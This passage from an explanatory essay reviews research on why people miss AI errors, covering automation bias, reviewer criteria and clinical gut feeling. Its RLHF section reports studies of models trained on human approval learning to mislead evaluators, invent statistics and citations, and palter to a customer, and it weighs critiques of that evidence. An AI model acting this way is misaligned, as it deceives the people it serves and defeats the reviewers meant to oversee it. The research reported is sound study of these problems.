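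*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people found empty explanations as satisfying as useful ones, and in which explanations led people to accept more incorrect AI recommendations without improving the results. The paper's own experiments used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to judge forecasts of household energy use. Written explanations did not improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks, and seemed to make them worse at spotting forecasts based on abnormal data. These experiments did not test people, but they suggest that a second AI model used as a reviewer may also be misled by the first one's prose.

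Error C depends on whether people can separate how an argument sounds from how strong it is. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates between people and language models on a British political topic. Crowdworkers compared the debaters in pairs, and software separately determined the winners using a formal theory of argument. Language models dominated the crowd's ranking but did much worse under the formal rules, where humans remained competitive. The formal rules reflect only one theory of good argument, and the crowdworkers were judging persuasiveness, not looking for fallacies. Still, a reader who assumed that the more persuasive debater reasoned better would often have been wrong.

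### What training on human approval rewards

Training may select for convincing errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns from the scores of a reward model trained on raters' choices. If raters miss an error, the wrong answer can score as well as a right one, or better if the error makes the answer more satisfying.

Invented references are a clear example because they make an answer look sourced. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), readers can tell such an answer from one with real sources only by checking, a laborious step that people collecting preferences tend to skip.

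A small bias among raters can grow into a large one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens when raters favour answers that agree with them, but the same mathematics covers any trait. Training makes an answer more common by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose that a model which doesn't know a figure admits this in 90 drafts out of 100 and invents a figure in the other ten. Raters who compare the two kinds of draft prefer the invented figure three times in five. In the standard model of such comparisons, training then multiplies the odds of an invented figure by:

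1.5^β

Here β is how hard the developers push the model towards higher rewards, and 1.5 is the raters' odds of three to two. The share of drafts with an invented figure rises from 10 percent to 14 percent at a β of 1, 46 percent at 5, and 87 percent at 10. If the model had never invented figures, the share would have stayed at zero.

### An experiment with people, and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write short programs. Both models were small even for 2024. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without being told which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, ten students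 had ten minutes each and could run the code.

The table shows how often these evaluators accepted wrong outputs and how often they were mistaken overall. The researchers used two reward models for the questions, one built from ratings of similar arguments and one from general chatbot preferences.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted: before | After | All judgements mistaken: before | After |
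|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. The evaluators were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes most people well over ten minutes to read. The evaluators therefore had to rely on the model's argument, and training had changed how the model argued. In one case the trained model invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

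In a 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the study's code. During training, the code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never received the passages, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

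They then repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model, Llama 3.1, and giving both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50. When they cut the text off again, Llama 3.1 learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose, so the original result may also depend on the older model. The program task had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut off. A tight limit on output length may also have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to follow.

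This badly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. A model that cannot find the right answer but is rewarded for good-sounding arguments can learn little besides how to produce them. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their model still got 28 percent of the questions wrong, and nobody tested how convincing those wrong answers were. The faulty setup also resembles what happens in practice when raters don't open the source. Like that reward model, they judge an answer without the text that would show whether it is right.

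### Answers that satisfy without being true

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. It found a similar pattern in a simulated shop, where an AI assistant helped a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G. In a third of the 3,600 scenarios, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature. In another third it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the rest it left this unclear.

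Before RLHF, when the feature was absent, Llama-3-8b claimed 12 percent of the time that it was present. When the assistant couldn't know, it made that claim 21 percent of the time. After RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction, these rates rose to 68 and 85 percent. When the feature was present, the assistant said so 98 percent of the time, up from 88 percent. Together, these rates imply that the assistant's information supported about 73 percent of its positive claims before training and only 39 percent afterwards. Meanwhile, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent.

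The model's internal estimates had not deteriorated as much. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. People reading its answers could not have seen those estimates.

Training also increased paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues studied, judging by how much worse people's purchases were. A reviewer who relies on noticing conflicts with memory may miss it, because each sentence may be correct. When human raters labeled misleading language, their agreement was barely better than chance, with scores between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

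The shop was set up so that pleasing the customer often conflicted with telling the truth, and the reward came before the customer could find it out. On more varied tasks, training raised the four kinds of misleading language by only about 8 to 10 percentage points. Both this study and the one by Wen and colleagues applied RLHF to models with seven or eight billion parameters, and neither shows how large the effect is in Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

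Current models could mislead people either less or more than earlier ones. Developers now train models heavily on mathematics and code, where software can check the answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, their models became more accurate and misled people far less often. But software can't check whether a briefing on bus lanes is fair. Training can also make models more persuasive when developers aim for that. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study of 76,977 people and 19 models in which training methods and prompts increased persuasiveness far more than model size did.

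### A weaker signal or a higher criterion

Repetition and added explanations make people readier to accept true and false claims alike, which points to a higher criterion. The evaluators in the RLHF experiment behaved differently. Wen and colleagues report how much approvals rose as well as how much errors rose. If the share of correct outputs stayed the same, as it nearly did, the two figures reveal which errors the evaluators were making:

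extra wrong outputs accepted = (rise in errors + rise in approvals) ÷ 2

extra correct outputs rejected = (rise in errors − rise in approvals) ÷ 2

For every 100 outputs, this gives:

| Task and reward | Rise in approvals | Rise in errors | Extra wrong outputs accepted | Extra correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 15.6 | 11 | 5 |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 7.4 | 8 | −1 |
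| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 14.4 | 14 | 0 |

The evaluators had lost some of their ability to tell right from wrong, whatever one thinks of the training that produced the outputs. If they had only become more lenient, they would also have rejected noticeably fewer correct outputs, which they didn't. With 250 questions in each setting, the changes in the last column could easily be chance, but the larger rises in accepted errors are harder to dismiss. In the first setting, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Leniency can't explain that, since about half the answers were right and accepting all of them would have produced an error rate of only about 50 percent.

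Fluency only partly explains why evaluators missed errors. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed easily. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its fallacies subtler. Programs written after training, however, were harder to read than earlier ones. They contained fewer of the obvious faults that evaluators looked for first, and they often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Both the wrong arguments and the wrong programs lacked the signs people had been using to recognise errors.

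The evidence supports both effects, but in different circumstances. Smooth wording, length and a confident tone mostly make reviewers need more doubt before they act. The sense of error itself becomes less reliable when reviewers can see no difference between wrong outputs and right ones, either because the AI system polishes everything equally or because training has removed the telltale faults. A planner who has become too trusting can compensate by flagging weaker doubts. But if nothing suggests that the 14 percent figure is wrong, the planner needs evidence from outside the text, such as the study the figure supposedly came from. A reference beside the figure would help only if the planner opened it, because a model can invent references too.

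## How a usually correct machine changes the reviewer

People who work with the same system every week learn how often it is right, and this can change how they read its next draft. Whether the planner opens the reference beside the 14 percent figure, for example, may depend on how earlier briefings turned out. If the planner looked up a few references in each of the last forty briefings and every one held up, looking up another will seem a waste of an afternoon.

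The machine's good record could lead the planner to read less closely and so never doubt a false sentence. Or the planner might doubt the sentence but decide that the machine is probably right. The planner sends out the error either way, but could report a doubt, if asked, only in the second case.

### Errors of omission and commission

Research on this began in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the work of watching instruments. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote about automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for a stronger description, in which people treat the machine as infallible and trust it blindly instead of looking for information.

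Researchers distinguish two resulting errors. A pilot makes an error of omission by overlooking a fault because no warning light came on, and an error of commission by shutting down a healthy engine because a warning light did. The planner would make an error of commission by passing along the 14 percent figure. If the briefing left out that the scheme abroad had closed after two years, failing to notice the gap would be an error of omission.

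Gut feeling is less likely to help with omissions, because the draft contains no sentence that could conflict with what the reader knows. The planner would have to think of the closure unprompted. Nearly all the recent experiments test errors of commission, so they give little idea of how often reviewers miss what a draft leaves out.

### Rare errors and the criterion

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported this "prevalence effect" in 2005, after having people search cluttered images for targets, much as baggage screeners search for weapons. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target or, for a reviewer, the share of outputs that are wrong.

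The main cause seems to be a shift in the criterion. People who rarely find a target need more evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. In the earlier invented example of people reporting their own slips, a stricter criterion cut the share of errors they reported from 84 to 50 percent, and would also have cut their false alarm rate from 16 to 2 percent.

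The shift is sensible for someone who thinks a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, since false alarms will outnumber misses when there is little to find. An organisation that appoints a reviewer to catch rare, serious errors wants the opposite shift. The comparison with reviewing is loose, however, because people searching an image know what the target looks like, while the planner doesn't know what the next error will be. A planner who expects no errors may also stop reading carefully, which would lower d′.

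### Following a chatbot to a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do when a chatbot is sometimes wrong. Their three experiments involved 1,372 people and used seven puzzles like the one about the bat and ball, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o while working on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

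In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed it 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong. Another 121 people worked without it and got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with access got 71.0 percent right when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they never opened it.

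Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education (2026), at the business school where both work, adds in an account of the research that signals such as "a sense that something doesn't add up" appear to be suppressed. If so, people follow wrong answers because they feel no doubt, not because they feel doubt and decide to ignore it.

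The experiment doesn't establish this, because it did not record what people thought before they read the chatbot's reply. The wrong reply was also the answer that many people think of first. Someone who thought "ten cents" before asking the chatbot, and then read "ten cents" in its reply, had no different answer to give up.

Suppose the people who consulted the chatbot would have done as well alone as the group without it, getting about 46 of every 100 answers right. When the chatbot was wrong, they adopted its answer 80 times out of 100, so at most 20 of their answers could be right. They therefore lost at least 26 right answers by using the chatbot, or about a third of the 80. The rest of the 80 would have been wrong anyway. The loss may be smaller if people turned to the chatbot when a puzzle stumped them.

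Confidence ratings provide better evidence that people had no doubt. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 77 percent confident in their answers overall, compared with 65 percent for people without it. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately. They were slightly more confident when the chatbot was available (82 percent against 78) and, on average, about equally confident whether it was right or wrong. But the ratings may miss some doubt, because someone who doubted the answer and then deferred might have rated their confidence in the chatbot, not in their own reasoning. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which occurred even when the advice was wrong and participants earned money for accuracy.

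### Physicians with faulty advice

People trained in the weaknesses of AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

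Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 percent. The advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, so if these physicians matched the first group on the other half, they must have reached the right diagnosis in about 62 percent of the cases with errors. One reason the errors did not lower accuracy further may be that the physicians did not have to look at the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT.

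The trial had no group working without AI, so it is hard to measure how much harm the bad advice did. Some of the gap between the groups may have arisen because good advice helped the first, not because bad advice misled the second. The physicians also did not record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's recommendation, so a physician who accepted a wrong recommendation may have had no opinion beforehand or may have abandoned a correct diagnosis.

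*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found a similar gap among radiology residents. They chose the right next step for 84.0 percent of breast-imaging cases when a language model had estimated the cancer risk correctly, and for 67.3 percent when the estimate was deliberately wrong.

### Time, money and effort

If people accept wrong answers because they don't think hard enough, they should accept more when hurried and fewer when paid. Shaw and Nave tested both predictions. In their second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. But people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong already followed it so often without the limit (74.6 percent) that the limit made little difference (72.3 percent).

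In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly, and found out immediately whether they were right. They overruled 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent among participants without the payment and feedback. They also overruled fewer of its right answers, 7.8 percent compared with 12.4. If overruling the chatbot counts as flagging its answer, their d′, which measures how well they told wrong answers from right ones, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the others. Their criterion was only slightly lower (0.8 compared with 1.0), meaning they were only slightly more inclined to overrule the chatbot in general.

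With payment and feedback, people still did worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked alone. They solved 45.5 percent of the puzzles it got wrong, against 64.2 percent of the puzzles they did without it, a gap of about 19 points. Without payment and feedback, the gap was about 12 points (30.7 against 42.4 percent). The figures for working alone are based on one puzzle per person, so the gap may not really have grown, but there is no sign that it shrank. People did better with payment and feedback whether or not they had the chatbot.

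Feedback probably did more than the money. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference by itself. In the study, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports, and either accepted each figure or flagged it as wrong. They could see the table, so they didn't have to rely on a feeling.

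Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Having to type a number doesn't make an error harder to see. Some participants may have seen errors and let them pass to save effort. Others may have stopped looking closely once they realised that finding an error meant more work. The study can't separate these explanations, but both mean that people will accept errors for reasons unrelated to their ability to recognise them.

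Beck and colleagues made the first three of an AI's ten suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and this did not meaningfully affect how people did afterwards. The result gives little reason to think that three good briefings would make the planner careless, but the study did not test the effect of forty.

People's attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted their performance better than anything else. Sceptics caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. Perhaps sceptics compared more figures with the table. But they might also be people who check everything, so the result doesn't show that making someone more sceptical would improve their work.

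### A harsh grade from a machine

An experiment with teachers complicates the idea that sceptics make good reviewers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked more than 1,300 teachers in Greece to grade a piece of student work that already had a score of five out of ten. A checklist showed which parts of the answer were right. Some teachers received work that deserved an eight, so the five was too harsh, and others received work that deserved a two, so it was too generous. The researchers told some teachers that the score came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system.

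When the score was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 22 percent further from the right grade if the score was labeled as an AI's than if it was labeled as a colleague's. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that the teachers rated AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most did not want to use it for grading. But they apparently took a strict grade as a sign of rigour. Their ratings of the grader's ability and responsibility accounted for over half of the label's effect on harsh grades. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology.

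Because every teacher had the same kind of checklist, the label couldn't have made the error harder to detect. It could have changed how carefully they added up the points or how much they trusted their own total. A teacher who raised the grade from five to seven must have doubted the five, but one who left it alone may never have questioned it. The average distance combines both kinds of teacher. The experiment included no correct scores, so it can't show whether the teachers who corrected errors would have changed correct grades too.

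### Doubts that gave way

To find out whether someone had a doubt and abandoned it, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates beside the images. The system was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

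The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the level needed for a certain DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7 percent, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong without the AI switched to the right side, again in agreement with it. By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

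The 7 percent is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often experts deferred to the AI when it was wrong. It may also include changes that the AI didn't cause. An expert who estimates 27 percent one day may well say 23 percent two weeks later, and nobody repeated the task without AI for comparison.

In a statistical model of the experts' second estimates, their own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44, which suggests that they were compromising. If they had copied the AI, their earlier estimates would have had almost no weight. They evidently formed a view of the image again and then moved towards the AI's number. When they had only ten seconds, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. They were no more likely to follow the AI to the wrong side of 25 percent, but when they did, they ended up further from the truth.

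In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin disease. The physicians answered each question immediately before seeing an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. They then judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

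The table covers the cases in which either the physician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

| Who was right | Did a cited source seem to support the AI? | Cases | Physician's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | 121 | 93 (77%) |
| AI | No | 50 | 17 (34%) |
| Physician | Yes | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| Physician | No | 25 | 23 (92%) |

The third row shows physicians who had the right answer and gave it up. They could hardly have missed the disagreement, because they had just chosen a different answer. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, they abandoned the right one in 15 of 23 cases. When no source did, they abandoned it in 2 of 25. In terms of the chain, they noticed the mismatch but took it as a sign that they, not the AI, were wrong.

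The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random. Physicians whom the AI had already persuaded may have been more willing to say that a source supported it. But it is reasonable to change one's mind when a source appears to contradict one's answer, so these physicians needed a better way to judge the source.

Another experiment suggests that people can follow an AI's wrong answer to a question they would easily have got right alone. Participants in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) classified patterns of dark and light cells. On one type of pattern, a simulated AI gave the wrong recommendation. People working alone misclassified about 4 percent of these patterns, while people with the AI misclassified 35 percent, or 32 percent if the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. These error rates don't show whether people doubted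 the recommendation but followed it anyway, or barely looked at the pattern.

Recording a first answer has its own drawback, because it makes disagreements easier to notice. A physician who has just written "psoriasis" will notice if the AI answers "eczema", but one who reads the AI's answer first may never think of psoriasis. So these designs are good for studying how people respond to a disagreement, but they can't show how often an ordinary reviewer would have noticed one. The same effect may also be a reason to have reviewers answer first. Confidence ratings come closer to an ordinary review, but they don't show whether the person was confident in their own judgement or the AI's.

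People therefore accept a machine's errors both when they feel no doubt and when they disagree with it. Shaw and Nave's confidence ratings suggest that many people who followed the chatbot had little doubt, perhaps because it gave the answer they were already inclined to give. Chanda and colleagues' physicians clearly had a conflicting view and dropped it. The planner would probably act like the physicians on Error A, where the 2017 opening is a rival answer, and like the chatbot users on Error B.

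### When the machine is the better bet

Dropping a doubt is sometimes reasonable. If the machine is right more often than the reviewer, the reviewer is more likely to be wrong when the two disagree. Shaw and Nave accept this and write that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

Suppose the reviewer is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, then:

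chance that it is the AI = *q*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

The counts in Chanda and colleagues' study imply that their AI system was right in 87.5 percent of cases, while the physicians on their own were right in 70.8 percent. From these rates, the formula gives the AI a 74 percent chance of being right when they disagreed. It was in fact right in 171 of 219 disagreements, or 78 percent. If the physicians had always taken the AI's answer, they would have scored about five points higher than they did by using their judgement. They rejected the AI's correct answer in 61 cases and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 17.

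This is a serious objection to treating every accepted error as a lapse. Deferring to a good adviser will sometimes lead to a wrong answer, and an experimenter who looks only at those cases will make the policy look foolish. Shaw and Nave's participants had less reason to defer, since their chatbot was wrong about half the time, though few could have known that from seven puzzles without feedback. Even with that error rate, the chatbot was slightly more accurate than the average person working alone.

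How far a reviewer should trust a doubt depends on the subject. In the invented figures used earlier, about two-thirds of the planner's doubts about the city's own bus lanes were justified, but only about one in seven of the doubts about schemes abroad were. The planner should therefore usually trust a doubt about the city's bus lanes, but usually trust the briefing when the doubt is about a scheme abroad. Using a single average for how often the AI is right would mislead the planner on one subject or the other.

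The argument also covers only which answer to adopt, so a reviewer can defer to the machine and still mention a doubt. A reviewer who always defers without doing so adds nothing to the machine's accuracy. A physician, for example, can accept the AI's diagnosis as more likely to be correct and still record that they had first thought of something else. If one doubt in seven is right and looking up a figure takes five minutes, it may be worth spending 35 minutes following up all seven to find the one error.

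### People who trust machines too little

Some people trust a machine too little. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when it outperformed human forecasters, and called this algorithm aversion. Other researchers have since found algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Both can occur, depending on the task and on what people have seen the algorithm do.

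In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 participants watch a generative AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

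Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and who didn't mind the risk, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. By this standard, participants bid too little, especially for the best tool, and didn't adjust their bids enough for the number of errors. The comparison is a little unfair, because participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted they could do it well. The study also measured whether people would use a tool, not whether they would catch its errors.

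Aversion doesn't necessarily make someone a good reviewer, since more suspicion also means more false alarms, and colleagues may start ignoring the reviewer's complaints. The teachers show that people can distrust AI in general and still defer to it on a particular grade.

### Error rates in experiments and at work

The AI systems in these experiments were wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, as was the advice in Qazi and colleagues' faulty group, and every grade the teachers saw was wrong. In a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI was right on the first ten images, to establish its credibility, and then wrong on 12 of the next 40. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that 27 radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the AI was right, but only 20 to 46 percent,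 depending on their experience, when it was wrong. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with a much better system. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with its help, and the system was wrong in 120 of those cases (2.3 percent). The pathologists changed 477 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 32 right diagnoses to wrong ones. Only 12 of those 32 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error, or about one for every 40 diagnoses corrected.

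Those 12 cases are a tenth of the AI's 120 errors. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other nine-tenths, since they may have got some of those cases wrong without AI too. But there is little sign here that a usually correct machine had stopped them from looking. They could also form an opinion without the AI, because they had the tissue in front of them and the training to read it. The planner has nothing comparable for judging journey times abroad.

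Evidence from everyday work is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics that compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by physicians who did not. The paper reports no detectable difference and presents this as strong evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot. But if the chatbot usually wrote what the physicians would have written anyway, the notes would look similar even if physicians had copied it. The comparison also doesn't show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

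Lower error rates make AI output safer overall, but they don't make the reviewer better at catching the errors that remain. The prevalence effect suggests the reviewer may get worse. If half of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, 100 get through. If only 20 are wrong and the reviewer catches half, ten get through. The organisation sees a tenth as many errors and may credit the reviewer, even though the reviewer now misses half of the errors instead of a fifth.

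## When an experienced reviewer's gut feeling deserves weight

The best evidence for gut feeling comes from medicine, where practitioners see similar cases every day and researchers can later find out who was seriously ill. Doctors, nurses and radiologists seem to pick up signs of trouble that they can't fully explain. But how well these feelings predict illness varies greatly between studies, and the conditions that make them reliable are often missing when someone reviews AI output.

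### Children who did not look seriously ill

In 2004, before seeing any test results, doctors in Flanders recorded two judgements about each of 3,890 children with a recent illness. One was their clinical impression of whether the illness looked serious, based on the child's history and examination. The other was whether they felt that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, could therefore identify the children who seemed fine on examination but still worried the doctor.

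The doctors had the impression that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill, but hospitals later admitted six of them with a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling about 46 of the 3,369, including two of the six, for a hit rate of 33 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1.3 percent. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, the number by which a gut feeling multiplies the odds of a serious infection. Here it was 25.5, which raised the odds from about 1:560 to 1:22. A worthless feeling has a ratio of 1. The planner's invented figures give a ratio of 19 for the city's own bus lanes and 1.5 for schemes abroad.

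The ratio of 25.5 depends on just two children. If the doctor had not had a gut feeling about one of them, it would have been about 13. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. Even a ratio of 7.9 would make the feeling worth following up, but the doctors had no such feeling about the other four children.

The doctors' gut feelings may also sometimes have reflected what parents knew about their children. The odds of a gut feeling were about 36 times higher when the parents thought the illness was unlike any the child had had before, and the researchers had told the doctors that a parent's behaviour could be a source of the feeling. The planner has no comparable source of knowledge about the scheme abroad.

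Other studies found weaker signals. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, studied 8,394 children in England with coughs and respiratory infections. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* covers 1,487 patients of 155 family doctors in Spain and reports how often a sense of alarm preceded a cancer diagnosis within two months. The table compares the three studies. The Spanish false-alarm rate is approximate and assumes few of the patients had cancer.

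| Study | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, children who did not seem seriously ill | 33% | 1.3% | 25.5 | 1.8 |
| England, children with respiratory infections | 38% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Spain, cancer | 59% | about 22% | about 2.7 | about 1.0 |

The Belgian ratio is so high partly because the doctors rarely reported a gut feeling. People who mention only their strongest feelings get a higher likelihood ratio, even if they are no better at telling who is ill. With the same d′ and the English false-alarm rate, the Belgian doctors would have had a ratio of about 4 and caught about five of the six children.

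The English study also raises the question of whether gut feeling adds anything to a good checklist. Once Turnbull and colleagues accounted for the child's age, wheezing and other signs, gut feeling no longer predicted admission to hospital. They again found no clear link for children whom the clinician had a gut feeling about despite rating them only mildly ill, a measure closer to the Belgian definition. However, they counted any admission for a respiratory infection, including croup, while the Belgian researchers counted only serious infections confirmed by tests. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* and found that studies also differ in what they mean by gut feeling.

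The English clinicians acted on their gut feelings, prescribing antibiotics to 82 percent of the children they had one about and 26 percent of the others. Treatment might have kept some of these children out of hospital, making the feeling seem less predictive than it was, though Turnbull and colleagues cite evidence that antibiotics make little difference to admissions.

Experience did not clearly make doctors' gut feelings more accurate. In Belgium, experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings that went against their clinical impression, and theirs were no more accurate than those of junior doctors. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually learn to recognise what causes the feeling and make it part of their ordinary assessment. In England, more experienced clinicians had gut feelings more often, but Turnbull and colleagues found no sign that these were more accurate. However,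 a smaller hospital study, *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling*, found that trainees' gut feelings were less useful than those of senior doctors.

### Nurses' worry

Nurses spend more time with each patient than doctors do, and they often find out within hours whether their worry was justified. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four hospital wards to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and whenever it changed. They collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient for one shift).

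On an average day, 0.15 percent of patients went on to need intensive care. After a rating of 3 or 4, the figure was 2.6 percent, with a likelihood ratio of 17.8. After a rating of 4, it was 5.8 percent, with a ratio of 40.4. Reviewers who did not know the ratings examined the records of 492 occasions when a nurse had thought a patient was getting worse, and agreed with the nurse in 77 percent of cases. They agreed with first-year nurses 68 percent of the time and with more experienced nurses 79 percent of the time.

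These are strong results, but the nurses could see the patient's temperature and blood pressure, so some of their worry was not intuition. The study couldn't separate hunches from conscious reasoning. Worry could also help cause the outcome it predicted. When a nurse's rating rose to 4, the nurse called a doctor or other clinician in 98 percent of cases, and that call may have led to the transfer.

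The clinician came to the bedside in only 43 percent of those cases. A worried nurse can complete the first five steps in the chain without anyone carrying out the sixth, which is to check.

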